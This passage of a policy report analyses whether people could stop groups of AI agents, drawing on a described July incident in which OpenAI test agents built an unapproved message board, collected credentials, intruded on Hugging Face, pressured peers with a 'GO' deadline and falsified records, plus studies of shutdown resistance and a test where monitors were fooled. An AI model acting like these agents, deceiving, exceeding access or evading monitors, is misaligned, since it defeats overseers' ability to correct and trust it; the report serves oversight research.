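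### Agents run by one company

If one health company runs all 10,000 agents, it has clear authority over them and can change their instructions in an afternoon. Its main difficulty is noticing a problem, because it may see only satisfied customers and not the empty waiting rooms at the clinics.

OpenAI was in a similar position in July. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July. According to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. A different set of agents had triggered the alarm by breaking into one of OpenAI's clusters, and OpenAI found the earlier intrusion while investigating that break-in.

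Other incidents took longer to become public. Independent researchers published evidence of the German wiki edits only in September. A week later, OpenAI confirmed an attack on RubyGems, a software service, that had happened two months before the one on Hugging Face. These dates don't show when OpenAI's staff first knew about the incidents. But outsiders revealed both the wiki edits and the Hugging Face intrusion before OpenAI did, which suggests that a company's disclosures are a poor guide to how often its agents misbehave. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Senator Andy Kim warned on 30 September that many incidents may never become public.

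Even a company that looks for incidents can have trouble finding them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies. A reviewer who read only a small random sample would probably miss cases that rare.

Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that detailed human supervision is often impossible, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of such monitoring at Anthropic. A METR researcher working inside the company played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher had planned in private, and METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately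 if they had also read the researcher's notes, much as monitors can read a model's written reasoning.

This is reassuring only while people and monitors can understand that reasoning. METR found that the leading models still had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, but that writing may become unreadable. At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," referring to an OpenAI model whose reasoning, in 2025, was not entirely in English and not fully understandable. Developers could train other models to interpret such reasoning, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

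Outside testers often arrive too late to help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test just before release could not have caught the July incident, because it arose much earlier in development. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, partly to check whether models have tried to work against the company during internal use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

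### What happens once a company investigates

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, is the most direct evidence on whether a company could stop its own agents if it tried. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. But it also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

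The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, which they would need to survive a determined search. They routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

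Both reassuring findings apply to cases where the company is already investigating or trying to shut the agents down, so they are little help in estimating how long a rogue deployment could run before anyone suspected it. The July incident is consistent with this. The agents went undetected for days, but OpenAI's security staff soon removed the ones they noticed in the company's cluster. The agents on the message board were not strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started their runs.

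METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, which fits Cotra's later forecast of about six months. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that public evidence could not rule out that agents had already set up such a deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July, although he doubted that they had. The later break-in at OpenAI's cluster had not been independently investigated at the time.

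Evidence from the autumn bears less directly on the finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agrees that Anthropic's models posed a low catastrophic risk as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they had little chance of noticing what the company missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of their review.

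On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. This matters because the Frontier Risk Report's reassuring finding depends on limits in what agents could do. None of the autumn evidence overturns that finding, but the finding describes models from early 2026. Anthropic alone trained three more internal models between July and October, and they may not have the same limits.

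### Whether agents would resist a shutdown

In July, US lawmakers proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* warns that models could resist shutdown and adds that people have already caught them trying to. The evidence review by Uuk and colleagues helps to show how much we can conclude from such reports.

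Three of the researchers independently scored each of the 19 studies on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Studies with an insufficient score on any of the three counted as "speculative", those with mostly cautious scores as weak evidence, and those with mostly good scores as strong evidence. The researchers then combined the studies of each property, accounting for whether each pointed for or against it.

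| Property | Meaning | Studies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a badly specified reward | 2 | Weakly plausible |
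| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Misleading others to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

The study counts in the table add up to more than 19 because some studies covered several properties. The overall verdict of "weakly plausible" summarises these grades. It is not a probability, because better experiments on the same models could raise a grade without the models becoming any more dangerous. Nobody knows how the eight properties combine, so the table can't be used to calculate a probability of losing control either.

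Self-preservation and autonomous replication matter most for whether people could shut agents down, but the evidence on both is limited. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in scenarios where they faced shutdown, and models took harmful action to prevent it. But harmful action was the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal in these scenarios, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. Pan and colleagues found evidence that models could replicate themselves, while Black and colleagues found that they fell short. These results support Semafor's claim that models have shown such behaviour in tests, but they don't establish that deployed agents would resist a shutdown, or succeed if they tried.

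The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, well before those in the July incident, and leaves out passive loss of control. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet no property received a grade above "weakly plausible". They also doubt that evidence about the most dangerous properties can ever be strong. No responsible researcher would release a model onto the open internet to see whether it could spread, so a weak grade for replication may reflect the limits of safe testing.

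### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's response to the July incident shows that a company can stop some of its work when it decides to. By 26 August, OpenAI had quarantined the weights of the research model involved, and its largest planned training run was on hold.

The quarantine is better evidence than the hold that people could still stop agents, because it took an existing model out of use. Holding back a run that hasn't started is much easier than ending one, since there are no agents to resist and no customers to lose a service. Neither step tested what would happen if agents opposed it. Both came late, about seven weeks after the first message on the July board and about three months after agents began writing on the German wiki.

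### Agents of many owners on one platform

The clinics' problem is harder to solve if patients use assistants from 30 different companies and all the assistants book through one website. The website's operator is well placed to notice the cancellations because every booking passes through its system. Each assistant company sees only its own customers' bookings, so it might mistake the cancellations for ordinary changes of plan.

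Authority is the hardest of the four conditions to meet here, because it is divided. The website's operator can limit bookings, bar accounts or close the site, but it can't change the agents' instructions. An assistant company can change the instructions of its own agents but not those of the other 29 companies' agents, and if it acts alone, its customers will get worse appointments. The operator may also have little wish to act. If it charges for each booking, it earns three times as much from an agent that holds three slots as from one that holds one.

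Authority over Moltbook is divided in the same way, since closing the forum does not switch off the agents. Closing it would have prevented other agents from reading a harmful instruction posted there, but would not have removed the instruction from the memories of any agents that had already saved it.

Governments could try to fill the gap. According to Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon?*, the Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The July attack fits that description well, but the clinics do not, because the harm there comes from thousands of ordinary bookings by models from several developers. Officials would have to decide which models to shut down.

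Courts face a similar difficulty, because an order needs a defendant. In September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. OpenAI is the obvious defendant there, but for the clinics, a court would have to choose among 30 companies, 10,000 patients and a website.

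Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked the senators to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. This could give each company a reason to restrain its own agents without putting anyone in charge of them all. It works best when a victim can show whose agent did the damage. A patient whose treatment came three months late would find it very hard to show which of 10,000 agents had taken her place.

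### Agents on many people's machines

Now suppose there is no website, and each agent runs on its owner's computer and contacts the clinics directly. The clinics could still discover the problem by comparing their records, and a legislature could ban multiple bookings. The hardest part would be enforcing the ban on every machine.

If there were 200,000 such agents and a public warning persuaded 95% of their owners to switch them off within a week, 10,000 agents would still be running. At least 99.65% of owners would have to comply to leave no more than 700 running, about as many as attacked Hugging Face. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the July agents were far better at hacking than a booking assistant needs to be, and most of the remaining agents might do no harm. But an appeal to owners could succeed by ordinary standards and still fail to stop a dangerous group.

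People may have more power over agents on private computers than one would expect from the number of machines. Many of these agents send each request to a model on a company's servers and would stop working if the company refused to answer. Agents with a million different owners might therefore depend on three or four companies. No company could cut off an agent that runs an openly available model entirely on its owner's machine.

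Even when nobody can reach all the agents, people can protect what the agents might damage. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told the senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. A person ran this attack, but the same defence would have worked against an agent acting on its own. The clinics could similarly ask for a deposit on every appointment, which would discourage multiple bookings whoever ran the agents.

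This kind of protection has to be in place at every possible target, because an attacker needs only one to be unprepared. Gaudette said many small and midsize US utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks effectively.

### When stopping costs too much

Under any of these arrangements, people may be able to stop the agents but depend on them too much to do so. Suppose the clinics have relied on agents for five years and have cut their booking staff from 40 to four. If the agents stopped, roughly nine patients in ten would be unable to book. The clinics would know about the problem and have the authority and a working switch to stop the agents, but they would be very reluctant to use it. They could still impose a limit of one booking per patient with little disruption, because the agents would go on doing the rest of their work. People may therefore be able to redirect agents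 long after they have lost any practical ability to stop them, provided that the agents follow the new rule.

AI companies may already be becoming dependent in this way. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Taken literally, this means a month's work would take them a year without AI. Informal polls like these probably exaggerate. By METR's measure of overall progress, Anthropic's models improved at only about 1.9 times the earlier rate, but METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI. It also found that human researchers still controlled the process, which suggests that Anthropic could do the work without AI, though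 much more slowly.

Competition also makes it harder for a company to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Two months later, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and preparing to go public. Much of the acceleration came before Amodei's appeal, and Anthropic faces the dilemma that Fortunato describes for any company that slows down alone, so the report doesn't prove that he was insincere.

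Governments make the same argument about one another. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst said at the hearing. Gallego doubted that a country with such tight internet restrictions would allow rogue agents to "go crazy" in its economy. His point is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer hers, because China could strictly control its agents and still develop new models as fast as possible.

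Ernst's argument concerns a pause in development, which sacrifices far more than shutting down one group of agents. Ending the July attack a week earlier would not have made the United States lose its lead over China. The difference is smaller if a company can't stop one group without stopping everything else, for example because all its agents share the same model and servers. Companies could avoid much of that loss by building systems that let them shut down any one group while the others keep working.

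## Signs that separate benign autonomy from dangerous independence

A company that can shut down one group of agents while the others keep working still has to know which group to shut down. How much the agents do on their own is a poor guide, because agents that work for hours without asking anyone may be doing exactly what their principals want, while others may ask permission often and still hide important information. Several organisations have proposed better signs, but most of these describe a single AI system, so anyone monitoring an agent society needs additional ones.

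### Seven indicators of loss of control

Intelligence analysts use a method called indications and warning to spot threats early. They list the behaviour they would expect before an attack, such as troops gathering at a border, and then look for it. Mariami Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology apply this method to AI. Their list of seven indicators draws mainly on four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts.

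| Indicator | What the AI system would do |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursue goals of its own while appearing to cooperate |
| Manipulation | Exploit vulnerable users, or work with other AI systems to get around human control |
| Deception | Give people false beliefs by lying or leaving out important facts |
| Self-preservation | Try to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtain access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits |
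| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursue an unintended goal that worked in training but fails or does harm elsewhere |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually lose its good behaviour while in use |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found examples of all seven signs by February 2026, in experiments or in real products. They also wrote that there was no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for loss of control. Both claims can be true if the signs are common and actual losses are rare, but then a single sign is weak evidence that a loss is near. Common Dreams describes a similar pattern in everyday use, where researchers found hundreds of incidents of deception, most with low stakes. The researchers want public bodies to track such incidents as governments track disease outbreaks. Tracking could reveal a trend even if each incident means little, as long as the trackers account for the growing number of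 AI users.

The Institute for Security and Technology also sets warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research or controlled tests. Levels 2 and 3 cover isolated and then repeated incidents in products. Level 4 includes cases that combine three or more indicators, involve strategic concealment or cause measurable harm. The July incident fits Level 1 because it began in a controlled test, but it also fits Level 4 because the agents worked together to get around controls, gained unauthorised access, falsified some records and damaged another company's systems. The scale seems to be based on the assumption that dangerous behaviour will move from the laboratory into products, and it has no obvious level for agents that break out of the laboratory.

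Other schemes separate features that a single scale combines. In its June progress report, METR (2026) grades incidents by overreach (how far an agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) separates an AI system's motives from its ability to evade monitoring. One of the five misaligned motives it lists is sycophancy, or seeking approval at the expense of truth. Sycophancy is easy to overlook because an agent that tells people what they want to hear seems to be under control.

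An observer also has to consider the conditions an agent works in. In April, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urged policymakers to ask what a very capable model will do when it has a difficult goal and some autonomy. Ten weeks later, the agents on the July board had both a difficult goal and some autonomy.

### How much autonomy people give agents

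Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use the company's models as agents, partly by measuring how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Working time is a rough measure of autonomy, since a better model may finish the same job sooner.

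Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had stopped approving every step and were watching for moments when they needed to step in, which would be a form of reserve control. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many serious mistakes people missed.

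The study also shows that autonomy and risk can vary separately. Anthropic's model Claude rated 998,481 individual actions, such as running a program or sending a message, for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Routine checks of computer systems on a heartbeat timer averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions.

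These ratings would be of limited use for judging an agent society. Anthropic could not reliably tell which actions came from the same agent, so it had to rate each action separately. If a hundred agents carried out a plan in small, harmless-looking steps, every step could receive a low risk score.

### Whether a group is more than its members

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want to replace loose talk of emergence with a test based on information theory, which measures how much one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Information about a group's future can be unique to one agent, redundant because several agents each carry it, or synergistic because it is available only when the agents are considered together. Riedl and Rosas would call a group's behaviour emergent only if there is synergistic information about an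 outcome that matters for the task.

One version of the test takes the information that the group's present state gives about its next state, then subtracts the information that each agent gives separately:

score = I(group now; group next) − sum of I(each agent now; group next)

Suppose many pairs of agents choose red or blue every day. In some pairs, each agent's choice looks like a coin toss, but whether the two agents match stays the same from one day to the next. Other pairs are copies that always choose the same colour as each other and repeat it the next day.

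| Pair | What the group's state predicts | Information from the group | Information from each agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agents | Whether they will match tomorrow | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Copies | Which colour they will choose tomorrow | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |

A thousand copies would score −999, even if they were all attacking the same company. That score is correct, because the formula measures how well agents complement one another, and copies acting in lockstep don't. A low score therefore doesn't show that the agents are safe. Most of the agents on the July board were instances of one model, although their different tasks and roles might still have produced some synergy.

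In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tried the test on groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they needed to react differently from one another.

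Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which every agent had an invented personality, and 200 in which the agents also had to think about what the others might do. All three sets showed synergy, but only the agents that considered one another settled into stable, complementary roles. A principal could therefore use instructions to change how a group coordinated, but the three sets did not differ significantly in how often they found the target.

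The test is much less useful for monitoring a single group. When tested individually, only about 3.5% of the groups gave a statistically significant result on the score above, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence for synergy came from combining hundreds of groups, and an operator may have only one.

Size is another obstacle, because the full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more agents. Researchers often examine pairs instead, but the 1,200 agents on the July board form 719,400 pairs, and checking all of them would still miss patterns that involve three or more agents. Riedl and Rosas add that researchers define synergy in several ways, some of them based on incompatible requirements. Even a reliable result would not show whether a group was dangerous, because good teams also have members who complement one another.

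### Six criteria for a group of agents

The criteria below are this report's own synthesis of the proposed signs and the evidence from real cases. Nobody has tested how well they predict harm.

| Question | What to measure | Benign reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the agents' goals trace back to a principal? | The share of sampled actions that serve an instruction in a way the principal would accept | Nearly all of them do | Agents pursue aims that nobody assigned |
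| Are their channels approved and readable? | Where messages travel, and how many a person can follow | The operator provided the channel and can read it | Agents built the channel or write in a form people can't interpret |
| Do they comply with an order to stop? | How many stop in unannounced drills, and how quickly | All stop and stay stopped | Some delay, carry on or restart |
| Do they put peers before principals? | What agents do when a peer's request conflicts with their instructions | They refuse the peer or ask a person | They help the peer and conceal it |
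| Do they gain resources or access beyond the task? | The group's money, computing power and permissions, compared with what the task needs | Access matches the task and ends with it | Agents collect access in case it proves useful |
| Does the group survive the end of its task? | Agents, messages and shared files that remain active afterwards | Activity ends, or a person renews it | Agents carry on, or new ones rebuild the group |

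**Goals.** An agent's behaviour is more worrying if its principal would not recognise the goal as theirs, though this can be hard to judge if the instructions were vague. A link to the assigned task is weak evidence that the behaviour is benign, because almost any action can seem to serve a task if an investigator accepts enough steps in between. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tests and began collecting access and login details for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". An investigator could still trace this behaviour back to the test, but OpenAI would not have accepted it. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. Such investigations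 would provide better evidence than an agent's own explanation.

**Channels.** OpenAI points out that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. Unapproved channels often began when one agent left a note, usually for its own later use, and other agents found it. The first note on the earlier board, on 12 May, asked about a missing file, and its author doubted that anyone would answer. By 26 June, agents had administrator access to the repository that held the board. A single note is weak evidence of danger, but replies to it deserve attention. Approved channels can also be dangerous, because a public forum like Moltbook can openly carry harmful instructions.

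A drill in which agents are ordered to stop can succeed even if a small group would disobey. If 300 of 10,000 agents would ignore the order, a drill with 100 randomly chosen agents would miss all of them about one time in 20. Agents might also obey only because they recognise the drill. A failed drill doesn't always show disobedience, since some agents may never have received the order. When an operator ends an agent's run, this shows that the operator has power over the agent, but not that the agent would have stopped when asked.

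How an agent responds to a peer's request is informative only when the request conflicts with a principal's instructions, because accepting a colleague's request is otherwise normal teamwork. OpenAI gives an example of how agents could manipulate one another into unintended behaviour. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. An agent may help its peers without being loyal to them, perhaps because it expects something in return or has nothing left to lose.

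**Resources.** An operator that gives agents broad permissions from the start may never see them overreach, because they don't need to break in anywhere. Checking agents individually can also hide what the group has gained. If 1,000 agents each keep $5 of unspent budget in a shared account, the group has $5,000 that nobody meant it to have, even though no single agent has taken much. Agents may also need more than their principal expected, so an open request for extra access is usually a good sign.

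**Long survival** is a weak sign of danger, because agents that maintain a website or monitor a power station normally run for a long time, and a dangerous group can do its damage in a few days. It is more worrying when a group re-forms after a disruption, as happened when new agents rebuilt the message board in July. Stopping every agent may not be enough if other agents can still find their notes.

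### The criteria in four cases

In the table below, the coding team is the planner, executor and reviewer that Lee and colleagues use as an example, and the simulated town is the one Park and colleagues built in 2023. "Unknown" means that the published accounts discussed in this report don't give enough information to answer the question.

| Question | Coding team | Simulated town | Moltbook | July 2026 board |
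|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals trace back to a principal? | Benign: all three agents serve the assigned program | Mostly benign: designers gave the agents cooperative goals | Unknown: people prompted many posts, but nobody knows what share | Worrying: agents began with an assigned test, then some sought access for the group |
| Channels approved and readable? | Benign if the developer set up the channel | Benign: conversations took place inside the simulation | Mixed: the forum is public, but readers can't tell who wrote a post | Worrying: agents built the board without approval, though people could later read most of it |
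| Comply with an order to stop? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown: closing the site stopped posts but did not test the agents' obedience | Unknown: OpenAI ended runs, but its account mentions no order to the agents |
| Peers before principals? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown: some replies went along with attacks, but nobody knows whether the agents acted on them | Worrying: agents followed peers into work that their instructions ruled out |
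| Resources beyond the task? | Unknown | Benign: no sign of access outside the simulation | Unknown: posts exposed possible access keys, but there is no documented case of agents using them | Worrying: agents took login details and control of other systems |
| Survives the end of its task? | Benign: the team exists only for its task | Benign: it depends on the researchers' simulation | Unclear: the forum has no final task, and many early agents fell silent | Worrying: new agents rebuilt the board, and later ones used its notes |

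The coding team has several unknowns because it is a hypothetical example. In a real team, the reviewer might approve faulty code to help the executor finish. The team's developer should leave those cells blank until there is evidence, rather than assume that a familiar arrangement is safe.

The July board has five worrying readings, but the row on stopping is marked unknown in all four cases. This is a serious gap, because independence means continuing despite an attempt at correction. Some of the July agents ignored pause requests from other agents, but that doesn't show they would have ignored one from OpenAI.

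The table also shows why a total score can't replace the criteria. A coding team that failed only the test on stopping could be more dangerous than a forum with three mildly worrying readings, especially if the team had access to a bank's computers.

### Why strange talk is a weak sign

People notice strange talk first because it is public and easy to quote. In Riedl's guessing game, one agent based its choice of number partly on its experience of herding cattle. The agent was playing the personality its instructions gave it, but anyone who saw only that message might have wondered what had gone wrong.

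A sign of danger is less useful the more often harmless groups also show it. Suppose one group in 100 is dangerous. This figure and the percentages below are invented.

| Sign | Dangerous groups that show it | Harmless groups that show it | Chance of danger if it is present | Chance of danger if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange talk | 80% | 40% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Access taken without permission | 50% | 1% | 34% | 0.5% |

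In the example, strange talk raises the chance that a group is dangerous only from 1% to 2%, even though most dangerous groups talk strangely. Unauthorised access raises it to about one in three. But half the dangerous groups never gain such access, so its absence lowers the chance only to 0.5%.

Strange talk from agents can still help an investigator decide where to look. Agents that call themselves a swarm might be imitating science fiction or describing how they work, and checking their assignments and access would help the investigator tell which.

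### Why calm is not proof of safety

A group of agents can look calm because it hasn't yet faced the conditions that make it misbehave. In the test behind the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A trial with only solvable tasks might have produced a quiet, well-behaved group. Developers should also observe agents that are stuck, short of time or missing a tool they need.

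The records may also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, warns that an AI system might manipulate the information its controller receives. A single false log could produce six reassuring readings, so readings from the same log are not independent evidence. Network records, bills and complaints from outsiders are harder for the same agents to falsify together.

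People sometimes see the signs but misjudge them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI, another team had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. This fits Patel's inference that those who dealt with the outage did not know about the messages. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

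A rule to pause any group that had both an unapproved channel and access beyond its task might have helped. It would have given OpenAI grounds to act by 26 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But this rule draws on hindsight, and nobody knows how many harmless groups it would also have stopped. A company could find out by applying it to its past records before relying on it.

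### Which signs would reveal passive loss of control

Agents could look benign on all six criteria while people passively lost control. The agents would pursue assigned goals through approved channels, stop on request and take nothing they weren't given. Observers would have to measure what people do, as well as what agents do, to notice the problem. Boudreaux told RAND that the trends matter most and suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles.

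A falling override rate can mean that an AI system is making fewer mistakes or that people are catching fewer of them. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a year, and people correct 80 of them one year and 18 the next. If the system made 100 mistakes in the first year and 20 in the second, people caught 80% and then 90%, so their supervision improved. If it still made 100 mistakes in the second year, they caught only 18%. An organisation could tell the difference by inserting some deliberate mistakes and measuring what share of them people catch.

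Anthropic's data have the same ambiguity. Its staff intervened 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. But on difficult tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, so part of the supervision depended on the agent asking when it should. An agent that wrongly stopped asking might just seem more convenient.

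Time per case is easier to measure. An official who decides 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If AI prepares 960 cases a day and the official still signs every one, that leaves 30 seconds. The records would show human approval either way. The range of decisions left to officials needs to be tracked separately, because an official could have plenty of time for each remaining case after AI had taken over most kinds of decision.

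None of these trends would reliably reveal agenda control, because people can override an AI system's recommendations often and still never see the options it left out. Boudreaux tells RAND that he writes down his own ideas before asking a model, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. Organisations could similarly have committee members list options before seeing the AI system's shortlist, then count how many are missing from it. This measure would work less well after years of relying on AI, because people might no longer think of options that it doesn't usually suggest.

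Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking how many people belong to the groups that can settle a decision, and testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people. Usage figures can't replace such a test. A later study by Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but this doesn't show how well they could work without it. The clinics that use booking agents could test this by having their staff do the booking for one day each year. If the staff could book 80% of patients one year and only 40% the next, the clinics would know they were losing the ability to manage without agents while they still had time to train more people.
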